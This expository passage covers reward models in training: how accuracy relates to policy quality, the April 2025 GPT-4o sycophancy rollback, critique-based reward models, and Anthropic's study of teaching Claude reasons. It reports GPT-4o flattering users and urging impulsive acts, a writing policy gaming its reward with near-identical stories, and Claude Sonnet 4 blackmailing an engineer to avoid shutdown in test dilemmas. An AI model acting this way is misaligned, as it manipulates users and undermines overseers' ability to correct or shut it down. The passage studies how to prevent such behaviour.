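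Accuracy matters more as training goes on. For the first couple of passes, a learned reward model worked better than the gold model. With longer training, however, the gold score levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may fall. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, where there is no learning to slow down.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap in creative writing. Their reward models picked the better of two stories, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning models were more accurate on pairs of human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with them reached a lower peak in gold ratings than policies trained with the models that answered immediately. One reasoning model also produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy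 to 82.3%. Making the reward model larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

It is unclear whether readers would agree with the gold ratings. Like the quick models, the gold model answered immediately, so it may favor the same kinds of stories. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to judge, it preferred the stories from the quick models' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, when a quick model's policy had its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line, which a human reader would soon have noticed.

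### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. A biased reward signal contributed to the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

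OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and it also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings may therefore be only part of the cause.

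Suppose a new signal from users' ratings is added to a model's main reward signal. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more when 0.3w > 0.2(1 − w), or w > 0.4. Near 0.4, a small change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training favours.

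OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same bias as the new reward signal and was a poor check on it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

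In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user knows immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but may take weeks to find out whether the advice was good. The ratings came before the consequences, like the step-by-step verdicts in Balogh's simulation, so collecting more of them would not have helped.

### Reasons as well as verdicts

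A verdict shows which of two answers is better but not why. A reward model can also reach the right verdict by luck, since there are only two options, and training then reinforces whatever poor reasoning led to it. Li and colleagues tested whether written reasons help. Their reward models wrote a critique of two answers before choosing one, and learned from 60,000 comparisons. For 12,000 of these, people had also written critiques. A separate program learned from the human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, and could then write similar lists for the other comparisons. A reward model earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus for covering the listed points accurately, and nothing for a wrong verdict.

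A reward model built on the small language model Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9 across seven benchmarks when it learned from verdicts alone, and 69.2 when it also had the bonus and guidance based on human reasons. Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 verdicts, and scores rose with the number of critiques. In a separate comparison, a policy did better on three tests when a reward model trained this way supplied its rewards. However, a much stronger language model turned the human critiques into lists for training, so some of the improvement may have come from that model's knowledge.

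Reasons also mattered in an experiment on Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from causing harm in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

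Selecting the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model was a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in these situations. This looks like the result of a gap in the training data, since nearly all of Anthropic's training data for good behaviour had come from ordinary chats, in which the AI could only talk, whereas in the dilemmas it could also act.

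Examples in which the AI explained its decision in terms of its values worked much better, lowering the rate to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%. In another set, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice. This set achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens, even though it contained no such tests of the AI. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on the test-like cases.

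Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice taught ethical reasoning and not just the right answers. Similarly, if a father explains that toys go in boxes so that his daughter can find them again, she could work out what to do in her grandparents' kitchen, where he has never praised anything. But the quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training on advice.

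These results concern Claude's behaviour, not the accuracy of a reward model. In most of the experiments, Claude learned by imitating written examples and received no reward, so its policy may have improved without any change in how well it judges behaviour. To test judgement, researchers could have models trained on advice and models trained on test-like cases score other systems' responses to new dilemmas, then compare the scores with careful human verdicts.
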